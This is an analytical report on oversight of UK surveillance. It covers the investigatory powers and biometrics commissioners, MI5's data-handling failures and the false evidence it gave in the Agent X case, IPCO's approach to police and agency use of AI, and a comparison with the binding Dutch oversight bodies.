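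### One commissioner in two posts

In February 2020, weeks before his term as Surveillance Camera Commissioner was due to end, Porter wrote in *A Farewell* (2020) that he still did not know what would happen to his role. He stayed on for the *Bridges* appeal. In March 2021 the government appointed Fraser Sampson as both Biometrics Commissioner and Surveillance Camera Commissioner (Open Rights Group, *Surveillance Camera Commissioner*). The merger did not change the powers of either office. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Personal information charter* describes two statutory roles carried out by one full-time commissioner.

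Putting one person in charge of both offices made some sense, because facial recognition involves both cameras and biometrics, and MacGregor had found in 2014 that no commissioner's remit specifically covered police use of it. But the appointment did not fill that gap. Sampson still could not order the police to delete a custody photograph or inspect a camera system. When he took up the post, the Home Office was planning its revision of the camera code. Sampson (2021) suggested changes, but the department had ruled out changing the code's principles or reviewing which bodies had to have regard to it.

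One objection to the merger is that the two jobs are very different. The Biometrics Commissioner decides individual cases, much as a judge does, and has to be impartial between the police and the person they arrested. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner persuades and advises, often working closely with the police and councils. A commissioner who has helped a force introduce a new system may seem less impartial when that force applies to keep a suspect's DNA.

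Workload is another concern. MacGregor needed to work full-time on biometrics alone, although Wiles later did the job part-time with experienced staff. MacGregor also warned in 2014 that the law provided no deputy to decide cases if the commissioner fell ill or had a conflict of interest. After the merger, a single departure could leave both offices vacant, as happened in August 2024.

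## The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's powers, 2016 to 2026

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 abolished the Interception of Communications Commissioner, the Intelligence Services Commissioner and the surveillance commissioners who had overseen the police. A single Investigatory Powers Commissioner took over their work in September 2017. Like the earlier commissioners, the new commissioner must be a serving or former senior judge. The prime minister appoints the commissioner for three years, on the joint recommendation of the Lord Chancellor and the country's most senior judges. Removing a commissioner takes a vote of both Houses of Parliament, except in a few cases such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence. Sir Brian Leveson has held the post since 2019, with a team of judicial commissioners who are also senior judges.

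The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) does far more than the offices it replaced. In 2024 it authorised over 300,000 applications and warrants and carried out 393 inspections.

### The double lock

Under the old system, a minister signed an interception warrant and a judge might read it months later. The 2016 Act introduced the "double lock", which requires two decisions before interception starts. The agency explains why it needs the warrant and why the intrusion is proportionate, and a minister decides whether to issue it (for hacking by the police, a chief officer decides). A judicial commissioner then reviews that decision using the principles of judicial review, which means testing the minister's reasoning rather than deciding the case afresh. A commissioner who refuses to approve the warrant must give written reasons, and the minister can ask Leveson to reconsider.

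An urgent warrant takes effect before a judge has approved it, but lapses unless a judge does so within three working days. In 2024, 264 of the 3,058 warrants for targeted interception were urgent, as were 565 (nearly one in five) of the 3,028 warrants for hacking particular devices.

Some intrusive acts do not need a judge's approval. An older law allows the intelligence agencies to interfere with property, which can include secretly entering a building, with only a minister's signature. They obtained 436 authorisations under this law in 2024.

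The judges considered 6,095 applications for targeted interception and hacking in 2024 and refused nine. They also refused four applications of other kinds. So few refusals could mean that the applications were good or that the judges were deferential. The 93 cases in which the judges went back to the applicant with questions are more informative. In most of them, the applicant then provided enough new information or revised the application. The judges' review therefore seems to work mainly by making agencies improve their applications.

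Most of IPCO's 300,000 decisions are about communications data, and these do not go through the double lock. A police force sends its request to IPCO, where staff who are not judges decide about 25,000 requests a month. They aim to answer the more pressing ones within six hours. The share of requests that applicants marked as pressing more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, to 25%. Inspectors found that some authorities were misusing the category, and after IPCO raised this with them, the share fell to 18% by November.

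IPCO therefore inspects how authorities use permissions its own staff and judges have given. In Britain, the separate review Wills recommended happens only when somebody takes a case to a court or the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance.

### The European standard

In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights set out its requirements for bulk interception, in which an agency collects traffic from internet cables and then searches it. The case, which campaign groups and journalists brought after the Snowden disclosures, concerned the system that the 2016 Act replaced.

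The court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but required "end-to-end safeguards". A body independent of the government must authorise the interception at the outset, when the agency defines the operation's purpose and scope. The agency must assess at each stage whether its actions are necessary and proportionate. An independent overseer must supervise the operation and review it afterwards.

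The old British system of bulk interception failed because ministers authorised the interception, their warrants did not cover the categories of search terms that analysts would use, and analysts needed no prior internal approval for terms linked to a particular person, such as an email address. The court thought that the Interception of Communications Commissioner had provided independent and effective oversight, but that review after the fact could not make up for these defects in prior approval.

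The double lock supplies the independent authorisation, but it is less clear how tightly British warrants limit what analysts may look for. Each bulk warrant lists "operational purposes" for which staff may examine the material. According to IPCO, the agencies rely on the full range of purposes in the vast majority of their bulk warrants, and nobody has ever applied to modify one. If almost every warrant lists every purpose, the judge's approval does little to narrow the search. IPCO has been discussing with the government whether the purposes should be more specific.

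### Inspections and the power to compel

Of the 393 inspections in 2024, 157 were of police and other law enforcement bodies, 84 of local councils, 53 of prisons and 36 of the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. Councils rarely use covert powers, so inspectors first ask them for a written assessment and then decide whether to visit. Other inspections are much more thorough. For a review of undercover policing, inspectors visited every undercover unit in the country, interviewed staff and examined a selection of operations. The police accepted all 17 recommendations.

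Inspectors have also caught agencies misreading the law in good faith, a kind of fault that New Zealand's old inspectors-general missed. In 2023, they found arrangements under which companies voluntarily gave data to MI5. Some were telecommunications operators in at least part of their business. The official code of practice told authorities not to invite operators to disclose communications data under exemptions in data protection law. MI5 argued that no exemption was needed, because the public could learn from the relevant Acts that companies might share data with it. GCHQ took the same view.

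Leveson called it "wholly unrealistic" to expect customers to know such complex legislation, and ruled after the inspection that both agencies had misread the law. But he saw merit in their argument that the rule was unworkable, because an agency often cannot tell in advance whether a company holds the data as an operator. The government removed the rule from the code in June 2025, which brought the law into line with the agencies' practice.

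Section 235 of the Act requires public authorities and telecommunications operators to give a judicial commissioner any documents, information and access to systems the commissioner's work requires. Leveson invoked it when the Foreign Office withheld documents and in a dispute about data from the United States. An agreement between Britain and the United States lets British agencies obtain data directly from American companies. Some hold years of old messages, so a request about one email address can produce far more than an ordinary wiretap.

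IPCO thought MI5 was not considering this enough. MI5 replied that the judges had to consider only whether targeting the person was proportionate, not whether targeting each of the person's accounts was. Leveson disagreed. Without needing MI5 to accept his view, he used section 235 to require every authority to tell the judges how far back its request for stored data went. MI5 changed its procedures in late 2024.

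Leveson has less power over what happens after a warrant is approved. He can report, recommend and demand information, but mostly cannot give binding orders. Police forces, for example, manage intercepted material on an ageing computer system owned by the Home Office. The department planned to replace it in 2020, postponed this to 2025/26, and in July 2024 told IPCO that forces would have to develop their own replacements. IPCO called the lack of a coherent plan "unacceptable" and urged the Home Office, as it had for years, to make the issue a priority.

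Anyone, including an agency's staff, may take concerns directly to IPCO without breaking secrecy rules. IPCO received three such disclosures in 2024. Leveson found one unsubstantiated. Another contained too little information to investigate, and the third, about the prison service in England and Wales, was still open when he reported.

### Money and publication

Section 238 of the Act requires the Home Secretary to provide the staff, accommodation and equipment that the Home Secretary "considers necessary" for the work. The Treasury must approve the number of staff. The commissioner has a right to be consulted but no right to a particular sum. The 4% cut for 2025/26 came after applications for communications data had risen by 31.5% between 2020 and 2024. IPCO had also taken on several new duties since 2017 without extra money.

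In October 2024 IPCO made one saving by cutting the number of judges from 15 to 13 and their yearly commitment from 90 days each to 80. This reduced their total time by 23%, from 1,350 days a year to 1,040. IPCO says the cut has not reduced the service it provides for authorisations. That is plausible, because the number of warrants had stayed fairly steady, but the cut leaves judges less time to query weak applications.

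Section 234 governs the commissioner's annual report and lets the prime minister leave out material whose publication would harm national security or certain other public interests. In earlier years, Leveson also sent the prime minister a separate letter with details too sensitive to publish, but he did not need one for 2024.

Delay has been a more visible problem than redaction. IPCO's *Annual Reports* page shows that the 2023 report came out in May 2025, almost 17 months after the year ended. The 2025 report took ten months and came out in October 2026. Readers also have fewer ways to get information while they wait, because a recent change in the law gave material from or about IPCO an absolute exemption from freedom of information requests.

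### What the error figures can show

IPCO's breakdown by agency and power shows where the rise in the intelligence agencies' errors between 2023 and 2024 came from.

| Errors reported | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI5, bulk personal datasets | 43 | 113 | +70 |
| GCHQ, bulk interception and bulk hacking | 38 | 75 | +37 |
| All other errors by MI5, MI6 and GCHQ | 141 | 145 | +4 |
| Total | 222 | 333 | +111 |

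Nearly all of the increase came from two categories, and in both the agencies had started checking for errors more closely. MI5 had started stricter audits of the reasons staff must record when they search a bulk dataset. At GCHQ, staff were reporting more and internal reviews had improved. If conduct had worsened generally, errors would probably have risen in other categories too. This makes IPCO's explanation more convincing than the totals alone would.

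Readers still cannot tell from the figures whether staff made more or fewer mistakes than before, because nobody knows how many mistakes earlier, weaker audits missed. MI5's dataset errors had also more than doubled, from 20 in 2022 to 43 in 2023. IPCO does not publish how many times staff searched the datasets, so readers cannot work out an error rate. IPCO could produce rates that can be compared across years by checking a random sample of searches in the same way every year.

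The 1,730 reportable communications data errors in 2024 amounted to 0.50% of the 345,567 authorisations, up from 0.35% in 2022. Part of the increase came from new Home Office guidance, which treated some online banking, streaming and delivery records as communications data. Some public bodies did not apply the guidance and kept obtaining these records under other laws. Most of the errors were slips such as a wrong digit in a telephone number, but in 294 cases public bodies obtained data without authority under the Act.

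The code of practice requires authorities to report these errors within five working days, but section 231 requires the commissioner to inform the people affected only when an error is serious. Under the Act, a breach of someone's human rights does not by itself make an error serious.

In 2024 IPCO investigated nine communications data errors that might have counted as serious. In these cases, police trying to reach someone in danger went to the wrong address because of an administrative mistake. Leveson decided that the people living there had not suffered significant harm, and did not write to any of them. Those people knew that the police had come to their door, but someone whose telephone records reach the police by mistake would normally not know, and so would have no reason to complain to the tribunal.

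### When the supplier makes the mistake

Early in 2024, it emerged that a telecommunications operator had been giving authorities inaccurate records because of a fault in how its systems retrieved them. The effect on each request appeared minor, but the problem extended to every police force and most other law enforcement agencies. The commissioner had little role in responding, because the authorities had followed the rules and a supplier's mistake is not a "relevant error" under the Act.

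The Home Office led the response, although it also sponsors police use of the data. IPCO investigated far enough to satisfy Leveson that nobody had suffered harm, and approved a safer way to send requests to the operator until it fixed the fault. IPCO's limited role may have done no damage in this case, but no independent body had a clear duty to find out what had gone wrong and tell the people affected.

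IPCO usually learns of operators' errors from the public authorities that are their customers. In 2024, operators directly reported only 39 of their 360 errors, and public authorities reported the rest. IPCO sends summaries to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, which can take enforcement action.

The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 closed part of the gap by requiring operators to tell IPCO about personal data breaches connected with interception, hacking and communications data. If a breach is serious and telling the person affected is in the public interest, that person can be told and can seek a remedy at the tribunal. But a personal data breach is a failure of security that leads, for example, to the loss or unauthorised disclosure of data, so a system that retrieves the wrong record may not always qualify. Operators' mistakes also still do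 not count as relevant errors.

Similarly, the agencies do not have to report a serious data breach to the Information Commissioner's Office if it is also a relevant error, even though IPCO cannot enforce data protection law. IPCO has asked the government to look at this.

### Which uses of AI the office watches

In March 2025 IPCO published *IPCO's Scope of Interest in AI* (IPCO, 2025). Its main concerns are that AI may let authorities investigate more people and may change how far they intrude on the privacy of suspects and bystanders. A translation tool that let one analyst follow ten suspects instead of two would therefore interest IPCO even if every translation were perfect.

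The scope covers AI that helps staff apply for a warrant, carry out the surveillance, analyse the results, or decide what to keep, share and delete. In its annual report for 2024, IPCO says it looks for systems that operate autonomously, adapt to new information, or generate outputs such as text, images or predictions. Inspectors now ask authorities about such systems. The report describes these questions as a way to learn how authorities use AI, and does not yet give findings on whether they use it lawfully.

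IPCO has disagreed with the government about data for training AI. The 2024 Act created a lighter regime for bulk datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. The government's draft code suggested that using a dataset to build and test machine learning models could help to place it in this class. IPCO agreed that the intended use was relevant, but said it might count against placing the dataset there, depending on what the model was for. Any agency that wants to put a whole category of such datasets under the lighter regime will have to persuade a judicial commissioner that the category has proper limits.

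Privacy International argues that the 2016 Act leaves serious gaps on AI, and wants the law to ban some uses of AI, especially in automated decision-making. Its analysis of how the agencies use AI rests partly on assumptions, because so little is public. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, defended the Act at an IPCO event in November 2026 but said it needed continued review as AI develops, EconoTimes reported.

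The case of the innocent people whom GCHQ wrongly linked to terrorism shows one gap. As IPCO said in a comment Martin quotes, "intelligence can sometimes simply be wrong", but the Act defines an error as a failure to follow its rules. An AI model could wrongly pick out an innocent person even if everyone who used it had a valid warrant and followed the code. The error statistics might never include such a case, and the commissioner might have no duty to tell the victim.

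### A checklist for judging an AI model

Section 246 of the Act requires the commissioner to maintain a Technology Advisory Panel, which advises on how technology is changing and on ways to use investigatory powers with less intrusion. Its chair, the computer scientist Muffy Calder, once hoped to measure intrusion mathematically, for example by comparing data on a few people over a long period with data on a few people over a short one. She told Computer Weekly that too much depends on context and that she doubts there will ever be a numerical measure.

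The *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), from IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, consists of questions arranged by the four stages of a model's life. A police force could use them, for example, when it wants software to search recorded calls for a suspect's voice.

1. **Concept.** The force asks whether the software would be a minor improvement or a step change in scale, and why it needs AI when a simpler method might do. It considers what would follow from a false match or a missed one, which biases it cannot avoid, and who will decide when to retest the model. It also asks whether more intrusion during training could mean less later. Training on more real calls, for instance, might reduce the number of false matches.
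2. **Development.** The questions turn to the data used for training and testing: where it came from, how sensitive it is, and whether the force could use less. The test recordings should resemble the calls that the software will search. If an outside company supplies the model, the force asks how competent and open the company is, and whether police data could leak back to it.
3. **Operation.** The force asks whether this particular investigation is a suitable use of the model, whether staff can understand the results, and whether they could stop the search partway to avoid producing more than they need. It also asks whether people can realistically check the output.
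4. **Exploitation.** This stage concerns what happens to the results. The force asks who will see them, whether those people understand the software's limits, and how anyone will report harm that follows from a mistake. It also asks whether the results will go straight into another model without a person looking at them.

The questions about false matches and human checks matter because even accurate software can flag far more calls by strangers than by the suspect. Suppose that the force searches a million calls, of which the suspect made 20. The software recognises 19 of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. Staff who check every flagged call will then listen to about 1,000 calls by strangers, and fewer than 2% of the flagged calls will be the suspect's. Using software that is 99.9% accurate on innocent callers could therefore still be disproportionate, depending on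 how urgent the case is and what else the force could try.

The checklist is practical, but a force that ignored it would break no rule. The Panel says that it is neither IPCO policy nor the legal test of proportionality, and that its questions have no correct answers. Announcing the checklist in April 2025, IPCO (2025) added that the Panel makes no decisions and that its advice cannot constrain the judges. A judge might still ask some of the questions before approving a warrant.

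### Doubts about the Panel

In 2025 the Panel had six members, each contracted for 20 days a year, or 120 days in total. MI5, MI6 and GCHQ had a combined budget of £4.5 billion in 2024/25. Calder told Computer Weekly that members have overlapping expertise and know whom to ask for help, and that she works more days than her contract requires. The Panel is only one part of IPCO, which also has inspectors. Even so, the Panel's 120 days must cover advice to the judges, inspections and research into new technology across some 600 authorities.

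Critics also think the Panel is too close to the agencies. Three of its members were academics, and the other three had backgrounds in defence or intelligence, including at least two who had worked for GCHQ. The Panel does not advertise vacancies, and candidates must pass the most intrusive level of security vetting. Calder replies that members are there as experts and do not represent anyone. People who have built surveillance systems probably know best what to ask about them, but they may also take for granted things an outsider would question.

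Vetting has kept at least one outsider out of IPCO, in effect letting MI5, which IPCO oversees, influence who could inspect it. IPCO tried to hire Eric Kind, an expert on the 2016 Act, as its head of investigations, but MI5 objected that his work with privacy groups raised doubts about his reliability with secret material. The Home Office refused him clearance. A court later found the refusal unfair, but IPCO had by then abandoned the appointment.

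Section 247 gives the Panel its own power to demand documents and information. It has never used this power, and Calder says the Panel works through trust. Caroline Wilson Palow of Privacy International objects that "we must verify, not trust alone", and says MI5 knew for years about serious breaches without telling ministers or its overseers.

It is also unclear how often the judges ask for the Panel's advice in important cases. In January 2025 the Home Secretary gave Apple a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the means of complying with future warrants. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud storage from Britain. Computer Weekly understands that Leveson approved the notice without consulting the Panel, although IPCO will neither confirm nor deny that a notice exists. Calder would not discuss the case, but said that the judges consult the Panel appropriately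 and that nobody has ignored its advice in her time there.

Outsiders cannot check this, because the Panel's full reports are classified. Ian Brown, a consultant on internet regulation, suggests that Panel members give evidence to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, in private where necessary. Calder thinks more formality would gain nothing and make the work bureaucratic. But the committee already handles secret material, so its members could compare the Panel's advice with the judges' decisions in private.

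## What the Investigatory Powers Commissioner was not told or not shown, 2014 to 2026

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner can demand any document and access to any system that the work requires, but must know what to ask for. The commissioner did not learn until February 2019 that MI5 was breaking the law in a computer system it used to store and analyse intercepted messages and other data obtained under warrants.

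### MI5's data stores

For security reasons, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, in *Liberty and Privacy International v Security Service* (2023), called this system only a "technology environment". MI5 first approved it for use in October 2010. By law, MI5 must destroy every copy of intercepted material once it no longer has a valid reason to keep it. MI5 had a policy for reviewing and deleting data but did not apply it in parts of this system, so material stayed there after MI5 had no valid reason to keep it. MI5 did not fully know what the system contained.

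The tribunal pieced together from internal papers who knew about the problem and when.

| Date | Inside MI5 | Outside MI5 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Staff record that MI5 is keeping a "vast amount" of data it does not need | Eight days later, the Interception Commissioner inspects MI5 and finds a good level of compliance |
| January 2016 | Staff identify a legal risk from data in "ungoverned spaces" | |
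| December 2016 | The risk of breaking the law is already "red" on MI5's risk register | The Home Secretary hears of the red risk, with few details |
| March 2017 | Staff say MI5 cannot assure outsiders that it is handling information lawfully | Officials tell the Home Secretary that MI5 takes the risk seriously |
| October 2018 | Board members hear that systems are not handling data lawfully | MI5 tells the Home Office it need not brief the commissioner, because the risk is now "amber" |
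| December 2018 | An adviser urges the board to tell the commissioner as soon as possible | |
| January 2019 | A board committee decides to do so | A week later, MI5 writes to the commissioner that its work to implement the 2016 Act "has gone well so far" |
| February 2019 | | MI5 briefs the commissioner |

In August 2013, after the Snowden disclosures, an earlier commissioner, Sir Anthony May, asked every agency that intercepted communications how it stored and deleted the material, "with particular reference to every generic database". His office then inspected MI5 and found that some retention periods were too long and some deletion was inadequate, but accepted that MI5 could not significantly change its systems in the meantime. The tribunal ruled that MI5 had answered May properly, because MI5 did not yet know of the serious failings.

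By 2016 that excuse no longer applied, and the government conceded that MI5 should have notified its overseer then. From 2018 the code of practice set a deadline of ten working days, but the ten days began only once MI5's own procedures had established that there was an error. MI5 kept describing the problem as a risk, and the Home Office official responsible for overseeing it took this to mean that MI5 might break the law in future. The official never asked which legal duties were at stake.

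Sir Martin Donnelly, a former senior civil servant appointed by the Home Secretary to investigate, concluded in the *Compliance Improvement Review* (2019) that MI5 had not tried to hide anything. He blamed a lack of urgency and too few resources as the number of people using the system grew rapidly. The tribunal also found no evidence of concealment, but called the board's silence "a serious misjudgement". However, MI5 staff had warned the board in October 2018 that the commissioner might refuse to authorise more warrants until MI5 fixed the problem. The power to refuse warrants gives an agency a strong reason to obey the commissioner, but also a reason to delay reporting problems.

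### Warrants approved on a false basis

Before issuing a warrant, a minister must be satisfied that MI5 will handle the resulting material properly. The double lock, which requires a judge to approve the minister's decision, did not help when it took effect in 2018, because the judges had the same incomplete information as the minister. In May and July 2018, MI5 had assured the Home Office in writing that it would be ready to operate "in full compliance" with the new Act.

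Sir Adrian Fulford, the first Investigatory Powers Commissioner, acted quickly once he knew. Inspectors spent five days examining the system in March 2019. On 5 April, Fulford ruled that MI5 had handled data in an "undoubted unlawful manner" and in effect put it in special measures. Unless MI5 could show that it would treat new material lawfully, the judges would probably stop approving its warrants. By October, IPCO was satisfied with how MI5 handled new data, although the deletion of old material had barely begun. MI5 had meanwhile reported possible problems in a second system, some of which it had known about since 2016.

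The tribunal ruled that ministers had issued warrants unlawfully from late 2014 until Fulford's decision. The government had admitted this only for warrants from 2016 onwards whose material might realistically have ended up in the system. The tribunal also held that MI5 should have told ministers about serious, long-standing breaches when it applied for warrants, and that the Home Secretary had acted irrationally by not asking about the risks MI5 had reported. MI5 had also failed in its duty of candour to the tribunal in an earlier case about bulk communications data.

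Liberty and Privacy International, which had brought the case, asked the tribunal to quash the warrants and order MI5 to destroy the data. The tribunal refused both requests and awarded no compensation. It accepted that granting them would seriously damage national security, and found no evidence that the breaches had harmed any individual. It agreed with the government that nobody disputed MI5's right to collect the data, only how long it had kept it, and added that MI5 had kept only "a small proportion of the material" for too long. Readers cannot check how small that proportion was, because the public judgment gives no figure and the tribunal said that working out which warrants were unlawful would be impractical.

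The campaign groups argued that the whole system of oversight had failed because it relied on MI5 to report its own breaches. The tribunal disagreed, citing Fulford's vigorous response. That response is good evidence that a commissioner can correct a fault after hearing of it, but MI5's serious failings had lasted more than four years before MI5 reported them, so it is weak evidence that a commissioner can find one.

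### Why reading more warrants would not have helped

Suppose that a share *p* of an agency's warrant files contains a fault, and an inspector reads *n* files chosen at random. Each file has a chance of 1 − *p* of being sound, so the chance that all of them are sound is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one faulty file is therefore about 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. (The formula is approximate because each file the inspector removes slightly changes the odds for the next.)

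| Faulty files | Chance with 100 files | Chance with 300 files | Chance with 1,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| Any number, if the file does not record the fault | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The calculation assumes the inspector recognises every fault. If the inspector recognises only a share *d* of them, *p* becomes *p* × *d*. If one file in a hundred is faulty and the inspector recognises half the faults, reading 300 files gives a 78% chance of finding at least one.

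For MI5's storage failures, *d* was zero. A great many of its warrants may have been unlawful because of what later happened to the data. The warrant files did not record this, so an inspector could have read every file and found nothing wrong.

Sampling could still have worked if inspectors had drawn the sample from the storage system. Suppose they had picked 300 items at random and checked whether MI5 still had grounds to keep each one. If MI5 should already have deleted 1% of all stored items, the inspectors would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

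### Agent X

IPCO also inspects a sample of MI5's informant cases. Before each inspection, MI5 supplies a complete list of the informants it authorised during the period, and IPCO chooses which cases to examine. IPCO had never reviewed the case of Agent X when MI5 wrote to it in January 2022 about the BBC's interest in him. Agent X was a neo-Nazi who, the BBC reported, had used his position as an informant to abuse his partner, known in court as Beth.

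That month, the government asked the High Court for an injunction against the BBC. A senior officer, Witness A, gave evidence that MI5 had neither confirmed nor denied to the BBC journalist Daniel De Simone that X was an informant. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal said in *Beth v Security Service* (2025) that the government later accepted that this evidence was false. *MI5, Agent X and False Evidence to the Courts* (2026), by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, explains that an MI5 officer had told De Simone about X's role while trying to discourage him from reporting on X. The court let the BBC report on the case but not identify X.

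IPCO (2025) states that its inspectors examined the case in August 2022 and found that MI5 had kept poor records and failed in its duties towards the safety of the agent and others. They also concluded from MI5's own records that MI5 had disclosed X's status to the BBC.

When IPCO sent MI5 a draft report in February 2023 to check the facts, MI5 firmly denied the disclosure. IPCO asked for evidence at a meeting in April, and Sir Brian Leveson, the commissioner, asked again in writing that December. MI5 had no records from the time to support its denial, and instead repeated its assurances and sent copies of the evidence it had given to the High Court. IPCO then removed the finding, partly because De Simone's statement to the court did not mention a disclosure.

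The court evidence and MI5's denial came from the same false account, although the evidence looked like independent support for the denial. IPCO's chronology mentions no interview with the officer who had spoken to De Simone and no approach to De Simone himself, either of which might have settled the question.

IPCO says the disclosure was not material to its inspection, because MI5 should have kept a clear record of such an important decision whatever it was, and the final report criticised MI5 for not doing so. That is a fair point about record-keeping, but the finding that IPCO removed also contradicted MI5's evidence to the High Court. Beth's lawyers at the Centre for Women's Justice note in *IPCO report confirms 'serious failings' by MI5* that IPCO's findings later came out in legal proceedings. If the report had kept the disclosure, the courts might have had reason to question MI5's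 account sooner.

On 2 July 2025, the High Court concluded that MI5 had misled the court, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the commissioner and the special advocates (security-cleared lawyers who represent the interests of people excluded from secret hearings). The prime minister summarised the ruling in *Provision of False Evidence by MI5* (2025), a statement available on Parallel Parliament. Two earlier investigations into the false evidence, one by MI5 and one commissioned by the Home Secretary, had cleared MI5 of deliberate wrongdoing, the BBC reported in *MI5 false evidence was a serious failing, Cooper says*. The court found serious deficiencies in how both had been conducted and called for a new investigation, preferably under the commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson.

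The tribunal reached similar conclusions later that month. The Centre for Women's Justice, responding to the judgment, said the false evidence had led the tribunal to wrongly allow MI5 to defend itself against Beth's claim in secret. MI5 had also failed to disclose several internal policies.

Leveson explained in IPCO's *Investigation into the provision of false evidence to the High Court* that he could not formally begin until the prime minister extended his powers. The prime minister issued the necessary direction in September 2025. Sir John Goldring, the deputy commissioner, led the investigation with a small team. That December, Leveson wrote in IPCO's *Agent X Progress update* (2025) that they had examined many documents the courts had not seen.

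Goldring's report came out in July 2026. According to IPCO's summary, the officer who disclosed X's status knew throughout what he had done and did not report it, and others at MI5 also knew. X's file contained evidence that should have prompted further questions. MI5 twice wrongly assured IPCO that it had kept to its policy, and should "certainly" have made more checks before the second assurance. Lawyers assumed that staff who contributed to witness statements understood their duty of candour, and did not explain it. According to Irwin Mitchell, Goldring concluded that one senior officer had repeatedly told "lies" and that another had misrepresented what he had been told.

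This is much more serious than the data stores case, in which neither Donnelly nor the tribunal found deliberate concealment. Better record-keeping and training can reduce honest mistakes, but an overseer who is given a false account needs a way to check it against other evidence.

MI5 apologised to Beth and paid her compensation. In November 2026, the High Court decided that contempt proceedings against MI5 or its staff would not be in the public interest, although police could still pass any evidence of a crime to prosecutors (Reuters, *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence*, 2026). Contempt proceedings would have dealt with the false evidence given to judges, so they would not have directly penalised MI5 for misleading IPCO's inspectors.

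### The Foreign Office's documents

In the Foreign Office dispute, by contrast, the commissioner knew which documents he was missing. At an inspection in November 2023, IPCO noticed that applications for authorisations under section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994 referred to assessments it had not seen. Section 7 authorisations allow activity abroad that would otherwise be unlawful.

The Foreign Secretary upheld the department's refusal to hand them over on 3 July 2024, the day before a general election. The department instead offered a summary of the Foreign Secretary's conclusions, saying this "struck the right balance". IPCO could not have checked the minister's reasoning from that summary.

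According to IPCO, no public authority had refused the commissioner a document before. Leveson reviewed the matter himself and concluded that the minister had misjudged both the documents' relevance and the commissioner's remit. He sent the new Foreign Secretary his analysis with a formal demand for the documents. He received them that September, and the department later supplied similar ones promptly.

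IPCO had waited about ten months for assessments that the applications mentioned. A deadline for handing over documents, with a quick route to court if the Foreign Office objected, would have made it harder for the department to delay. If the applications had not mentioned the assessments, IPCO might never have known to ask for them.

### What the commissioner would have needed

The commissioner already had a legal right of access to MI5's systems, but he had no routine way of looking inside them without first hearing of a problem. In March 2019, inspectors took five days to establish that MI5 should have reported the data stores by January 2018 at the latest. With standing access, they could have sampled stored data years earlier. In the Agent X case, too, inspectors got closer to the truth by reading MI5's files than by accepting its answers. But a system may be too complex for visitors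 to understand, and an officer may leave a conversation out of the file, so inspectors would also need technical staff and time to question the people involved.

The commissioner also needed notice of new systems and of serious doubts about existing ones. MI5 approved the technology environment in 2010 despite several high risks, including a lack of policies on how staff should use it, and approved it again in March 2014 with high risks outstanding. If the law had required MI5 to send the commissioner these risk assessments, an inspector could have asked, before the system grew, how MI5 would delete the data. Donnelly recommended that MI5 build deletion into future systems and check it at each stage of development. He also wanted the Home Office to receive the minutes of MI5's board meetings. But the Home Office's failure to follow up the red risk suggests that whoever receives such documents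 also needs the expertise and the duty to question them.

Protected contact with staff might have helped most, because in both MI5 cases people inside the agency knew more than the commissioner. The *Compliance Improvement Review* reported that some of MI5's legal advisers had raised concerns about its handling of warrants. In the other case, several people knew that the account of Agent X was false. Staff already have a lawful route to IPCO, but none of the three disclosures it received in 2024 was about an intelligence agency. Permission to speak may not be enough for someone who fears losing a career or security clearance. Inspectors could reduce that risk by regularly interviewing analysts, technicians and lawyers without their managers present, so that a private conversation with IPCO would not identify anyone as a whistleblower.

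## Dutch and German overseers whose decisions bind, 2017 to 2026

Dutch inspectors routinely look inside the intelligence agencies' computer systems. Similar access might have uncovered MI5's data stores years earlier. The Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017 gives two bodies the work that one commissioner does in Britain. The Review Board for the Use of Powers (TIB) decides in advance whether the civilian agency (AIVD) and the military agency (MIVD) may use their most intrusive powers. The Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services (CTIVD) checks what the agencies do, both during operations and afterwards.

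### How TIB decides

An agency that wants to hack a computer first asks its minister. If the minister agrees, the request goes to TIB, which has two members with long experience as judges and one technical expert. They check whether the hack is necessary and as narrowly targeted as possible, whether the harm is proportionate to the aim, whether a milder method would do, and whether the request meets the Act's formal rules. If TIB finds the minister's permission unlawful, the agency may not go ahead.

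TIB processed over 30% more requests in 2024 than in 2023 (TIB, 2025). The number TIB rejected in 2024 comes from Security Management's *Toename inzet bijzondere bevoegdheden door inlichtingendiensten*, and the other figures below come from TIB's report for 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 4,445 | 4,615 |
| Requests rejected | 159 | 206 |
| Share rejected | 3.6% | 4.5% |
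| Share using the urgent procedure | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| Cases in which an agency wrongly used the urgent procedure | 14 | 4 |

More than half of the rejections in 2025 were at least partly about proportionality. Others resulted from carelessness, such as leaving out what an earlier use of the same power had produced. TIB judged that over a quarter of AIVD's rejections and about 15% of MIVD's were avoidable, and linked them partly to AIVD's decision to do less internal legal checking.

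The agencies revised about 70% of the rejected requests, for example by narrowing the list of targets, and TIB then approved them. TIB never approved the other 60, or 1.3% of all requests. Some of these targeted people or companies that posed no threat themselves but might hold information about someone who did.

British judges refused only about 0.15% of applications for interception and hacking in 2024. Even counting only requests that never passed, the Dutch share was almost nine times as large. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the systems cover different powers and a British judge may query a weak application that TIB would reject. One reason for the gap may be that TIB applies the five tests directly, while British judges review the minister's reasoning.

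TIB also sees some of the results of what it approves, because permission usually lasts three months and TIB must agree to each renewal. These results have made it sceptical of bulk interception from internet cables, which mostly captures the traffic of people the agencies will never investigate. The agencies expanded this work in 2025, but TIB thought it still produced too little useful intelligence to justify the volume of data, and it considers this when they request a renewal. The ministers say that cable interception has improved the agencies' view of hostile states.

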